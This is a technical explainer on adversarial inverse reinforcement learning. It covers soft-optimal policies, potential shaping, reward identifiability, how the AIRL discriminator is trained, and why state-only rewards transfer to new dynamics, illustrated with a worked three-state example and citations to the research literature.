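# Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and state-only rewards that transfer to new dynamics

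## What demonstrations reveal about a reward

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) infers a goal from examples of behaviour. It takes recordings of an expert, who may be a person or a program, and returns a reward function, a rule that scores each situation by how desirable it is. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced the method in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* because they wanted rewards that would still work when the surroundings changed. In one test, they learned a reward from demonstrations by a simulated four-legged robot, then used it to train a robot with two of its legs disabled, for which copying the original gait was useless.

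Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward written by a designer and finds good behaviour by trial and error. According to Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), engineers want to infer rewards because nobody knows how to write one for tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Economists want to infer them because a model of people's preferences can predict their response to an untried policy, such as a deep cut in Denmark's tax on new cars. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

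Both uses depend on getting the right reward, but many wrong rewards produce the same behaviour in the environment where the observer watched the expert. Even a perfect record of the expert's behaviour leaves exactly one number undetermined for every state of that environment.

### Soft-optimal behaviour

The Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r, and the dynamics T(s'|s,a), the probability of moving to state s' after action a in state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the total. A policy π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

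Under that objective, one action in each state generally has the highest value, and the best policy always takes it. Real experts are less consistent, so most work on the inverse problem adds the entropy of the action choice to the objective as a bonus for randomness. This entropy, −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and log k when it picks evenly among k actions. A soft-optimal policy maximises discounted reward plus this entropy.

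Two functions describe it. The soft Q-function Q(s,a) is the total, bonus included, that the agent can expect from taking action a in state s and acting soft-optimally afterwards. The soft value V(s) is the total it can expect from s before it has chosen. They satisfy

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

where E averages over the next state s'. The second line is a smoothed maximum: if one action is far better than the rest, V(s) lies close to that action's Q. When γ is below 1, exactly one pair of functions solves the equations, as Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain, and repeated substitution converges to it.

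The policy follows from a small problem in each state. The agent picks its probabilities to maximise

Σₐ π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)]

subject to their adding up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, and this requires Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) to be the same number c for every action. Hence π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − c). The probabilities add up to 1 only if c = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a), which is V(s). So

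π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), or log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = A(s,a).

The difference A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is the advantage of the action. An observer who knows how often the expert takes each action in each state knows the advantage function exactly, but nothing else about Q or V.

The bonus can also have a weight λ, called the temperature. A high temperature makes the choice probabilities more equal, and as λ falls to zero, the agent approaches always taking its best action. The formulas above use λ = 1.

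### A three-state example

Take an environment with states S, A and B. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. From A and from B the only move leads back to S. The reward depends on the state alone: r(S) = 0, r(A) = 1 and r(B) = −1, with γ = 0.9. (The layout comes from a proof by Fu and colleagues, who put the rewards on the return moves and did not discount.)

With a single move available in A and B there is no entropy to earn there, so V(A) = 1 + 0.9 V(S) and V(B) = −1 + 0.9 V(S). The two actions in S then have Q(S,a) = 0.9 V(A) and Q(S,b) = 0.9 V(B), which differ by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. That difference settles the policy:

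π(a|S) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.8)) ≈ 0.858, and π(b|S) ≈ 0.142.

The expert goes to the good state about six times in seven. Solving for the values gives V(S) ≈ 5.54, V(A) ≈ 5.99 and V(B) ≈ 3.99. The advantages in S are therefore about −0.153 for a and −1.953 for b, which are the logarithms of the expert's action probabilities, 0.858 and 0.142.

### The inverse problem

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, separate the statistical part of the task from the part that more data cannot help with. A soft-optimal expert takes every action with positive probability. If every state is also reachable from every other, a long enough demonstration will include every state-action pair many times, and counting will give the policy π and the dynamics T to any accuracy. The remaining inverse problem is to find the reward r given π, T, the discount factor γ and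 the temperature.

This problem is nearly unsolvable when the expert has no entropy bonus, because the observer learns only that the chosen action was at least as good as the others. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with that, since it makes every action optimal. So is any reward that is positive for the observed action and zero for the rest. In the three-state example, such an expert always takes a, so the observer concludes that A is no worse than B but can't tell whether the gap is 2 or 0.002.

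The soft-optimal expert reveals more about the reward, since the frequency of the worse choice indicates how much worse it is. The log-odds of a against b are 1.8. An observer who already knows that the reward depends only on the state can divide by γ and conclude that r(A) exceeds r(B) by exactly 2. Doubling every reward would raise π(a|S) to 0.973 but would not change the behaviour of an expert who always takes the best action. Entropy makes the problem better posed in the sense that choice probabilities vary smoothly with the reward and depend on its scale.

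The observer can recover the reward's scale only as accurately as they know the temperature λ, because doubling both the reward and λ leaves the policy unchanged. The expert's mistakes must also follow the model, with log-odds between actions proportional to differences in Q. Gleave and Toyer present the entropy bonus as a way to treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so that an imperfect demonstration doesn't have probability zero under the model. Economists derive nearly the same formula from a different assumption. In their models, Rawat and Rust write, the person always takes the best action but sees part of the situation that the observer does not, so a definite choice looks random from outside. If the hidden part enters as an additive shock with an extreme-value distribution, the choice probabilities take the same exponential form. A given human demonstrator may not fit either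 account.

### Potential shaping

One source of ambiguity remains for every expert, soft or not. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that the optimal policy stays the same if γΦ(s') − Φ(s) is added to the reward for each step from s to s', where Φ can be any function of the state and is called a potential. They wanted rewards that speed up learning, and their result shows which extra rewards a designer can safely add.

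Along a single path, the discounted additions to the reward are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each positive term cancels the next negative one, so over an endless path only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent cannot influence the state it starts in, so the addition favours no action over another. If the path stops after n steps, γⁿΦ(sₙ) is also left, and it depends on what the agent did. This is why *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) restricts the theorem to problems with an infinite horizon, or with an absorbing state in which the agent stays forever.

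The proof for soft-optimal policies takes three lines, and Gleave and Toyer give a version of it. It starts by guessing that the Q-function for the shaped reward r' is Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

- The value becomes V'(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a) − Φ(s)) = V(s) − Φ(s), because Φ(s) is the same for every action and comes out of the sum.
- The equation for Q' holds: r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) + γE[V(s') − Φ(s')] = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − Φ(s) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s). The equations have only one solution, so the guess is the solution.
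- The advantage is Q'(s,a) − V'(s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). It has not moved, and neither has the policy.

The argument holds for any dynamics, including random ones. In the three-state example, the potential Φ(S) = 0, Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = −1 moves the reward from the states to the actions that lead to them. Taking action a in S now gives a reward of 0.9, taking b gives −0.9, and A and B give none. The expert still takes a with probability 0.858. A program that learned this version would have a reward for taking a, which becomes wrong once a leads somewhere else.

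Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, shaping is the only change to a reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, that is sure to preserve the optimal policy. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends both directions to the entropy-regularised case. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the changes that preserve optimal policies in a given task, which can be a larger set. For example, with fixed dynamics and no entropy bonus, raising r(A) from 1 to 100 leaves a as the best choice, though shaping alone cannot turn one reward into the other.

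### One free number per state

For soft-optimal experts in a known environment, Cao and colleagues describe the whole set of candidate rewards in one formula. Their Theorem 1 takes a policy that gives every action positive probability, a discount factor below 1, and any function v of the state whatever. There is then exactly one reward for which the policy is soft-optimal and v is the value function:

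r(s,a) = log π(a|s) − γ E[v(s')] + v(s).

Solving the identity log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s) for r shows that no other reward works. The other half of the proof is to check that this reward has v as its value function. Substituting v into the equation for Q gives Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s). The smoothed maximum of that is v(s) + log Σₐ π(a|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities add up to 1. So v solves the equations, which have only one solution. Cao and colleagues prove that last step directly, by showing that the gap between the true value function and v is zero both at the state where the true value function would exceed v by the most and at the state where it would exceed v by the least.

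The policy therefore places no constraint on v. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk entries, but the policy has only k − 1 independent probabilities in each state, or n(k − 1) in all. This leaves n numbers free, one per state, and these are the values v(s). The three-state example has four state-action pairs and only one independent probability, the one in S, so three numbers are free.

| | True reward | Shaped reward | Reward with v = 0 |
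|---|---|---|---|
| a in S | 0 | 0.9 | −0.153 |
| b in S | 0 | −0.9 | −1.953 |
| return from A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| return from B | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| v(S), v(A), v(B) | 5.54, 5.99, 3.99 | 5.54, 4.99, 4.99 | 0, 0, 0 |

All three columns yield the same expert. In the last column, v = 0, so the reward is log π(a|s), the advantage, which describes only what the expert does. Subtracting the formula for one choice of v from the formula for another gives γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s), where Φ is the difference between the two value functions. So when the expert is soft-optimal and the observer knows the dynamics and the temperature, the candidate rewards differ only by potential shaping, averaged over the next state.

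Cao and colleagues tested reward recovery in an environment with ten states, five actions and a randomly drawn reward, using γ = 0.95. They gave a fitting procedure the exact policy and the exact dynamics, so there was no sampling error. From six random starting points, it found rewards whose policies differed from the true probabilities by about one part in ten thousand. The rewards were still wrong, because there were only forty equations for fifty unknowns, and the close fit to the behaviour did not reveal the error.

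One of the n free numbers is harmless, because adding a constant c to v adds (1 − γ)c to every reward, which does not change the policy in any environment with an infinite horizon. From behaviour alone, a reward can therefore at best be *identified up to a constant*, meaning that every reward in the allowed class that explains the policy differs from the true one by the same amount everywhere. This requires removing the other n − 1 degrees of freedom, either with more evidence or with an assumption about the form of the reward. Fu, Luo and Levine assumed that the reward depends on the state and not on the action.

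### Copying the policy without the reward

Someone who only wants to reproduce the expert's behaviour in the same environment can ignore all this. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced a method for doing so, GAIL, and AIRL borrows its training scheme. GAIL trains a discriminator, a classifier that receives a state and an action and outputs the probability D that the pair came from the expert and not from the learner. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round.) If the expert produces a pair with frequency p and the learner with frequency q, the best possible discriminator outputs p/(p + q). Training alternates between two steps. The first runs the current policy and adjusts the discriminator to separate the new samples from the demonstrations. The second adjusts the policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward that increases with D. The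 process settles when the learner visits each state and action as often as the expert does, and only the expert's own policy has those frequencies.

GAIL imitates experts well. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure walk. On the harder physics tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the humanoid, it matched the expert at every amount of data they tried, while supervised copying of the expert's actions never passed 60%.

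After training, the discriminator is no use as a reward. Suppose that in the three-state example the learner starts in S and begins by choosing evenly between a and b. The best discriminator outputs 0.858/(0.858 + 0.5) ≈ 0.63 for action a in S and about 0.22 for b, a clear signal to take a more often. These outputs reflect only the difference between this learner and the expert, so they converge as the learner improves. Once it matches the expert, p equals q everywhere and the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action, which is the reason Fu and colleagues give for ruling it out as a reward. A new agent trained from scratch on that constant would have only entropy to maximise, and would choose a and b with equal probability. AIRL keeps the alternating training but builds the learner's own action probabilities into the discriminator's formula, so that at the optimum the learned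 part of the formula equals log π(a|s) instead of a constant.

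## The AIRL discriminator and how it is trained

### Whole trajectories

*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) proposed building the learner's own probabilities into the discriminator. It started from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which treats each demonstration as a random draw from a distribution over trajectories. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one run. If transitions are deterministic, the model gives a possible trajectory the probability exp(R(τ))/Z, where R(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. The best-fitting reward makes the demonstrations as probable as possible. Finding it requires Z, which can't be computed by direct summation outside toy problems because there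 are far too many trajectories.

A discriminator avoids the sum. As in GAIL, the best possible discriminator outputs p/(p + q), where p and q are now the probabilities of the whole trajectory under the expert and under the learner. The learner's policy is a program that outputs probabilities, so anyone who runs it can compute q. Only p is unknown, and Finn and colleagues put the model in its place:

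D(τ) = exp(f(τ)) / (exp(f(τ)) + q(τ)), with f(τ) = R(τ) − log Z.

In a neural network, this amounts to subtracting log q(τ) from the input to the last layer of an ordinary classifier. Training the classifier to separate demonstrations from the learner's runs fits R and Z together. The best f is log p(τ) regardless of how the learner behaves, which Finn and colleagues suggested could make training more stable.

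Fu and colleagues tested this design, which they call GAN-GCL, and found that it failed on all but the simplest of four benchmark tasks when it had as many samples as AIRL. They attribute this to overfitting and to the high variance of estimates from whole trajectories. Fifty demonstrations of 1,000 steps each give a whole-trajectory discriminator only 50 positive examples, compared with 50,000 if every step counts separately. Small differences also accumulate over a trajectory. If the learner's and the expert's log-probabilities differ by 0.01 at every step, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 1,000-step trajectory differ by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. The discriminator can then separate the learner's trajectories from the expert's almost perfectly, but its output doesn't show which steps the learner should change.

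### Single steps

AIRL therefore classifies one state-action pair at a time:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)).

Here π is the learner's current policy and f is a learned function, the only part of the formula that changes when the discriminator trains. Dividing the top and bottom by π(a|s) shows that D is the logistic function of f − log π, so

log D(s,a) − log(1 − D(s,a)) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s).

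Once the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL, but in this formula D = 0.5 means that exp(f) = π. Since π now equals the expert's policy π_E,

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) = A(s,a).

In the three-state example, this is the v = 0 column of the earlier table.

Until the learner matches the expert, f contains something else as well. Let ρ_E(s) and ρ_π(s) be the shares of time that the expert and the learner spend in state s. For a given learner, the best discriminator makes exp(f)/π equal to the ratio of the two frequencies of the pair (s,a). The learner's frequency is ρ_π(s)π(a|s), so π cancels and leaves

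f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log [ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)].

The trajectory version has no such second term, because q(τ) covers everything the learner does. The single-step formula includes the learner's choice of action but not how often the learner reaches the state, so f has to account for that. *f-IRL* (2020), which proposes a rival method, argues that a fully trained f is therefore a function of the current policy and cannot be a fixed reward. For a learner that chooses a and b equally often, f is log(0.858/0.5) ≈ 0.54 for the move back from A and about −1.26 for the move back from B. Both values reach zero only when the learner visits A and B as often as the expert does.

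### The learner's reward

The quantity f − log π also serves as the learner's reward. Averaged over the learner's own actions, −log π(a|s) is the entropy of the action choice. Maximising the discounted sum of f − log π is therefore the soft-optimal problem with f as the reward, and the entropy bonus comes from the discriminator's formula. (When they describe the trajectory version, Fu and colleagues print this reward with the opposite sign, which would drive the learner away from the expert. Their algorithm and their derivation both use log D − log(1 − D).)

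GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D) in this convention, is never negative, whereas AIRL's can have either sign. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) treats the choice among these and two other functions of D as a setting to tune, and clips rewards beyond a maximum size. The sign matters in tasks where an episode can end early. Gleave and Toyer report that a one-legged hopping robot can learn seemingly competent behaviour from a constant positive reward that stops when it falls, so a good score on that task is weak evidence that a program has learned anything from the demonstrations. AIRL has a related problem. Its training data stop when the episode does, so the discriminator never learns a reward for the absorbing state that follows, and many implementations in effect set that reward to zero. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms on episodes of fixed length.

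*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) gives another account of the learner's step. When the discriminator is fully trained, the learner's reward is log(ρ_E(s,a)/ρ_π(s,a)), where ρ_E and ρ_π are the expert's and the learner's state-action frequencies. The average of this reward over the learner's visits is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ρ_π from ρ_E, which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. This direction of the divergence heavily penalises state-action pairs that the expert never visits, but puts little penalty on reproducing only some of the expert's behaviour.

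*f-IRL* disputes the equivalence because Ghasemipour and colleagues assumed a plain discriminator without AIRL's special formula. The objection is sound for f. But if f is flexible enough to fit the ratio, the learner receives the same reward under either formula, so their account still describes AIRL as an imitation method. It does not justify treating f as the expert's reward before the learner matches the expert.

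### Why f is a poor reward to reuse

Suppose that, after training, a designer uses f = log π_E as the reward in a new environment with the same states and actions. Cao and colleagues' formula gives this reward when v = 0, and the formula then no longer depends on the dynamics. The soft-optimal policy for this reward is therefore the expert's old policy, whatever the new dynamics are.

Suppose that in the three-state example, action a now leads to B and action b to A. An agent trained on f still takes a with probability 0.858, which now brings it to the bad state. An agent trained on the true reward would take b with the same probability. Fu and colleagues call the advantage a heavily entangled reward, because it scores each action by what the expert would have done in the original environment.

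### The reward term and the shaping term

AIRL's remedy is to restrict the form of f:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

Both g and h are learned functions of a single state, and training the discriminator updates both together. The action now affects f only through the next state s'. The discriminator's formula is otherwise the same, still with π(a|s) in the denominator.

The reward term g is meant to capture the expert's goal. The shaping term h is meant to absorb the environment's contribution, namely how good each state is for collecting later reward. With deterministic transitions and a state-only reward, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), so f equals the advantage when g = r and h = V. In the three-state example, take g(S) = 0, g(A) = 1 and g(B) = −1, with h(S) = 5.542, h(A) = 5.988 and h(B) = 3.988. For the step from S to A, f is 0 + 0.9 × 5.988 − 5.542 ≈ −0.153, the logarithm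 of 0.858. For the step from A back to S, f is 1 + 0.9 × 5.542 − 5.988 ≈ 0. The recovery theorem gives conditions under which g can differ from r only by a constant. When transitions are random, f(s,a,s') is only a one-sample estimate of the advantage.

The split does not disentangle the reward if g can also depend on the action, because the entangled reward g = log π_E, with h = 0, then fits the expert equally well. Fu and colleagues write the general formula with g(s,a) and use an action-dependent reward when they only want to imitate, but they restrict g to the state when they want the reward to transfer.

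The visit-frequency term from the single-step formula depends only on the state, so it ends up in g. In the three-state example, when the learner chooses a and b equally often, the best discriminator has f(S,a) − f(S,b) = 1.8, which fixes h(A) − h(B) at 2. The moves back to S then require g(A) − g(B) = 2 + 0.54 + 1.26 = 3.8, but the true difference in reward is 2. The estimate is too high because this learner visits B too often and A too rarely, and it falls to 2 as the learner's behavior approaches the expert's. If training stops early, the learned reward still reflects the learner's remaining mistakes.

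The designer transfers only g to the new environment, discarding h and the discriminator, and trains a new agent there with g(s) as its reward. Because h holds the values of states in the source environment, keeping it in a maze whose walls have moved would at first reward a learner for following a route that is now blocked. In principle, an agent with an infinite horizon and perfect optimisation would do equally well with the whole of f evaluated on the new transitions, since h only adds a shaping term to g.

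### How code libraries separate the two

Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) present *imitation*, an open-source library of seven algorithms, including AIRL and GAIL. *Introducing CleanIL for Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which announces a newer library, calls imitation the only well-maintained library its authors could find. The imitation documentation describes a ShapedRewardNet class that combines a base network, a potential and a discount factor. The base network corresponds to g and the potential to h.

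The standard base network in imitation takes both the state and the action as inputs, so g depends on the action by default. A user who wants a transferable reward has to switch the action input off. According to the library's *Reward Networks* page, saving a reward network also saves its wrappers, and the library implements potential shaping as a wrapper. A saved shaped network therefore still contains h, and the user has to extract the base network to get g. The library's most common wrapper also rescales rewards by their running mean and variance. This helps stabilise training, but for a soft-optimal agent, changing the reward's scale has the same effect as changing the temperature.

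econirl's *AIRL* page documents a version for small problems, which stores a separate value for each state. It makes the same split, and it warns users that the method's claim to recover rewards is narrow and requires a state-only reward.

### Algorithm 1, line by line

The training procedure in Fu and colleagues has seven working lines, and an eighth that closes the loop.

1. Obtain the expert's trajectories. Fu and colleagues trained an expert on the true reward, recorded its behaviour, and hid the reward from AIRL. Their benchmark tests used 50 demonstrations each.
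2. Initialise the policy π and the discriminator, which means g and h.
3. Repeat lines 4 to 7 for N rounds.
4. Run π in the source environment and record its trajectories.
5. Train the discriminator by logistic regression, with label 1 for the expert's steps and label 0 for the learner's. This adjusts g and h to raise log D on the expert's steps and log(1 − D) on the learner's. The probabilities π(a|s) are fixed numbers during this line.
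6. Set the reward of each step to log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π.
7. Update π on that reward with any policy optimisation method.

The program has to be able to act in the source environment, but it doesn't need a formula for the dynamics. Each time the reward changes, line 7 only has to improve the policy a little before the next round, rather than solve the whole reinforcement learning problem.

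For line 7, Fu and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much one update can change the policy. Each update used 10,000 steps of experience for the simulated robots and 2,000 for the pendulum. In a small problem with 16 states, they could instead compute soft-optimal policies by repeated substitution. Gleave and colleagues' code works with any of seven reinforcement learning algorithms, and its versions of AIRL and GAIL differ only in the discriminator.

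In the continuous control tasks, g is a linear function, a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the state, while h is a two-layer neural network. A linear g can reward forward speed, but it cannot give its highest reward at a middle value of any of those numbers. Most of the discriminator's flexibility is therefore in h, which the designer discards.

The learner's examples in line 5 come from earlier policies as well as the current one. Fu and colleagues observed that a reward fitted only to the latest samples tends to lose the signal it gave to earlier policies. Such a reward works for a learner that is already nearly expert, but a new agent in a new environment has to optimise it from scratch, which is hard. To reduce this problem, they mixed in samples from the previous 20 rounds. If D still contains only the current π(a|s), this departs from the formula, because the examples come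 from a blend of old and new policies. The discrepancy disappears once the policy has not changed for 20 rounds. Finn and colleagues had described a more exact treatment for trajectories, which replaces q with the density of the whole blend.

Fu and colleagues also set an entropy weight by hand, using 1.0 for a point moving through a maze and 0.1 for the Ant, Swimmer and Half-Cheetah robots. They chose their settings by grid search. In the theory, the weight is fixed because log π enters the learner's reward with a coefficient of exactly 1.

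Good results with one implementation of AIRL do not guarantee good results with another. Gleave and colleagues' version reached expert level on three of five simulated robots but performed about as well as a random policy on the standard Ant. Fu and colleagues had reported success on a custom Ant, so the difference may come from the environment rather than the code.

### The likelihood argument

In an appendix, Fu and colleagues argue that this procedure solves the maximum causal entropy inverse problem, meaning it finds the reward under which the demonstrations are most likely. They compare two gradients, the directions in which maximum likelihood and the discriminator would each change the reward. For simplicity, they leave out discounting and treat f as a single function of state and action.

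Let r have adjustable parameters, and let ∇ denote the derivative with respect to them. The log-probability of a demonstration is its total reward minus log Z, plus terms for the dynamics that do not involve the parameters. The derivative of log Z is the average of ∇r, summed over steps, on the trajectories that the model itself would generate. The likelihood gradient is therefore

Σₜ E_expert[∇r(sₜ,aₜ)] − Σₜ E_model[∇r(sₜ,aₜ)].

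A step in this direction raises the reward where the expert goes and lowers it where an agent that is soft-optimal for the current reward would go. (The model's trajectories match those of such an agent only if transitions are deterministic.)

Drawing samples from the model would mean training a new soft-optimal agent after every change to the reward. Fu and colleagues instead use importance sampling, drawing from a more convenient distribution μ and weighting each sample by the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under μ. Following Finn and colleagues, they let μ be an equal mixture of the learner's policy and a rough estimate of the expert's. Early in training, sampling from the learner alone could produce very large weights. For example, an action with probability 0.4 under the model and 0.001 under the learner would rarely appear, but it would get a weight of 400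 when it did. If the expert also takes that action with probability 0.4, the mixture reduces the weight to about 2.

The same appendix shows that improving the policy also makes it a better sampler. Minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the learner's trajectories from the model's is equivalent to maximising the sum of r − log π, because the dynamics appear in both distributions and cancel. AIRL trains the policy on this objective, with f in place of r.

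For the discriminator, the derivative of log D with respect to f is 1 − D, and that of log(1 − D) is −D. Collecting terms gives the gradient of its objective,

Σₜ E_expert[∇f(sₜ,aₜ)] − 2 Σₜ E_mix[D(sₜ,aₜ) ∇f(sₜ,aₜ)],

where E_mix averages over an equal mixture of the expert's and the learner's steps. The factor 2D is exp(f) / (½ exp(f) + ½ π). It stands where the importance weight stood, with exp(f) in place of the model's policy in the numerator and in place of the expert's policy in the denominator.

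The two gradients agree if 2D is the importance weight. That requires exp(f(s,a)) times the learner's frequency of visiting s to equal the model's frequency of the pair (s,a). Fu and colleagues state that this holds when the policy is optimal for the current f. *f-IRL* finds that exp(f) must also be the soft-optimal policy for f, with probabilities that add up to 1 in every state. Its appendix concludes that the weights are correct only at the global optimum, where the learner matches the expert, and that AIRL's gradient may be biased everywhere else. The three-state example shows why the extra condition is needed. For the learner that chooses evenly, the best f for the only move out of A is 0.54, so exp(f) is 1.72, which is too large to be a probability.

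Gleave and Toyer prove a more careful version for an environment with deterministic transitions and no discounting. They assume that f is the soft advantage for some reward r and that the learner is soft-optimal for r. Then exp(f) = π, and D is 0.5 at every step even if the learner is still unlike the expert. The discriminator's gradient becomes half the difference between the expert's and the learner's averages of ∇f. Since f = r + V(s') − V(s), the V terms cancel along a trajectory except at its two ends. If all trajectories start from the same distribution and finish in the same absorbing state, the result is half the likelihood gradient for r. The two gradients can therefore point in the same direction before the learner matches the expert, which *f-IRL*'s stricter test rules out. The condition is still demanding, and Gleave and Toyer point out that nothing guarantees that f is an advantage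 at any time during training. They offer the theorem as intuition for why AIRL often works, not as a proof that it converges.

When the discount factor γ is below 1, the cancellation fails because each state in the middle of a trajectory leaves a remainder of −(1 − γ)V(s), and the sum of these depends on which states the learner visits. Gleave and Toyer note that people routinely apply AIRL to discounted problems anyway.

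The three-state example also shows how training can swing back and forth. Suppose each round fits the discriminator perfectly and then makes the learner fully soft-optimal for the new f. The first f favours action a in S and, because of the visit-frequency term, also favours the state that a leads to. The learner therefore takes a with probability 0.968, well above the expert's 0.858. The next f favours B, and the learner takes a less often than the expert. The error in the log-odds of a against b changes sign every round and shrinks only by the factor γ, from −1.8 to 1.62 to −1.46. After twenty rounds, its size is still 0.22, and with γ close to 1 it would hardly shrink. If the learner moves its log-odds only halfway to the new optimum, each round removes 95% of the error. TRPO's limit on the size of each update can damp the swings in the same way.

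## Disentangled rewards and why they must depend on the state alone

Even if AIRL returns a reward that explains the expert perfectly, a designer may not be able to reuse it in a changed environment. Fu and colleagues precisely define this kind of reusability and then ask which rewards can satisfy the definition.

### The definition

Definition 5.1 compares two rewards over a set of dynamics 𝒯. A learned reward r'(s,a,s') is *disentangled* with respect to the true reward r(s,a,s') and the set 𝒯 if both have the same optimal policy under every T in 𝒯:

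π(a|s; r', T) = π(a|s; r, T) for all s and a.

Here π(·; r, T) is the soft-optimal policy for reward r under dynamics T. Equivalently, the two Q-functions differ only by a function of the state, and that function may depend on T.

The definition requires the policies to agree exactly, even in states that the expert never visited. Fu and colleagues leave for future work a version that tolerates small losses. Doubling the true reward generally does not meet this definition, because it makes a soft-optimal agent act less randomly. The definition lets only the dynamics vary and keeps the states, actions, discount factor and temperature fixed.

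When 𝒯 contains only the source environment's dynamics, a reward only has to explain the expert's behavior in that environment. Even the reward log π(a|s) passes this test. Cao and colleagues explain why this test is too weak by citing the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model fitted to the old rules poorly predicts what people will do after a reform.

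What it means to match the true reward up to shaping depends on whether the learned reward can depend on the next state. If it can, then r(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) is disentangled for all dynamics, because shaping preserves the soft-optimal policy under any T. If it depends only on the state and action, it can include Φ(s') only as an average under particular dynamics, which are those of the source environment when the reward is learned from demonstrations.

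Whether the reward is identified up to a constant depends on the inference problem, meaning the source environment and the class of allowed rewards. If it is, any reward in the class that fits the expert is disentangled for all dynamics with an infinite horizon. The converse is false, because a shaped reward that depends on the next state is also disentangled, even though it may differ from the true reward by a different amount at every step.

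### Shaped rewards under new dynamics

Take deterministic transitions, and write T(s,a) for the state that action a leads to. A learned reward that has absorbed some shaping is

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s).

Now let the dynamics change to T'. Adding and subtracting γΦ(T'(s,a)) gives

r'(s,a) = [r(s,a) + γΦ(T'(s,a)) − Φ(s)] + γ[Φ(T(s,a)) − Φ(T'(s,a))].

The first bracket is the true reward with proper shaping for the new environment, so it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The second is an error that gives the agent extra reward for any action that led to a higher-potential state under the old dynamics than it does under the new ones. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) traces the failure of rewards from adversarial imitation to this mismatch and to their dependence on the learner's policy.

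Fu and colleagues illustrate the failure with their undiscounted version of the three-state example, in which the agent receives the true reward on the return moves. The same potentials as before (1 for A, −1 for B, 0 for S) shift this reward to the actions in S. Fu and colleagues then swap the destinations of a and b.

| | True reward | Learned reward | Proper shaping after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
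| a in S | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| b in S | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| return from A | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| return from B | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Before the swap, the true and learned rewards both give +1 for a round trip through A and −1 for one through B. After it, a round trip that begins with a earns a true reward of −1, but the learned reward still gives +1. An agent that always takes the best action under the learned reward therefore goes through B on every trip, and its true total falls without limit. A soft-optimal agent takes a with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.88, because the learned rewards of the two round trips differ by 2. It averages about −0.76 of true reward per trip, compared with +0.76 if it were trained on the true reward.

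The shaped reward that depends on the next state still works after the swap. It is +1 for arriving in A, whichever action leads there, and −1 for arriving in B, so an agent trained on it switches to b.

### Theorem 5.2, premise by premise

Fu and colleagues state in Theorem 5.2 that if a reward r'(s,a,s') is disentangled for all dynamics, it must depend only on the state. The theorem needs two premises that are missing from its wording.

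The theorem requires the true reward to be state-only, a premise that Fu and colleagues give only in the appendix, just before the proofs. Without it, there is a trivial counterexample. If the true reward subtracts 1 for taking action b, a learned reward equal to the true one is disentangled for all dynamics, yet it depends on the action. *f-IRL* restates the theorem without this premise.

The learned reward must also not depend on the next state. Fu and colleagues allow this dependence by writing the reward as r'(s,a,s'), but the reward for arriving in A is then a counterexample, because it is disentangled for all dynamics but is not state-only.

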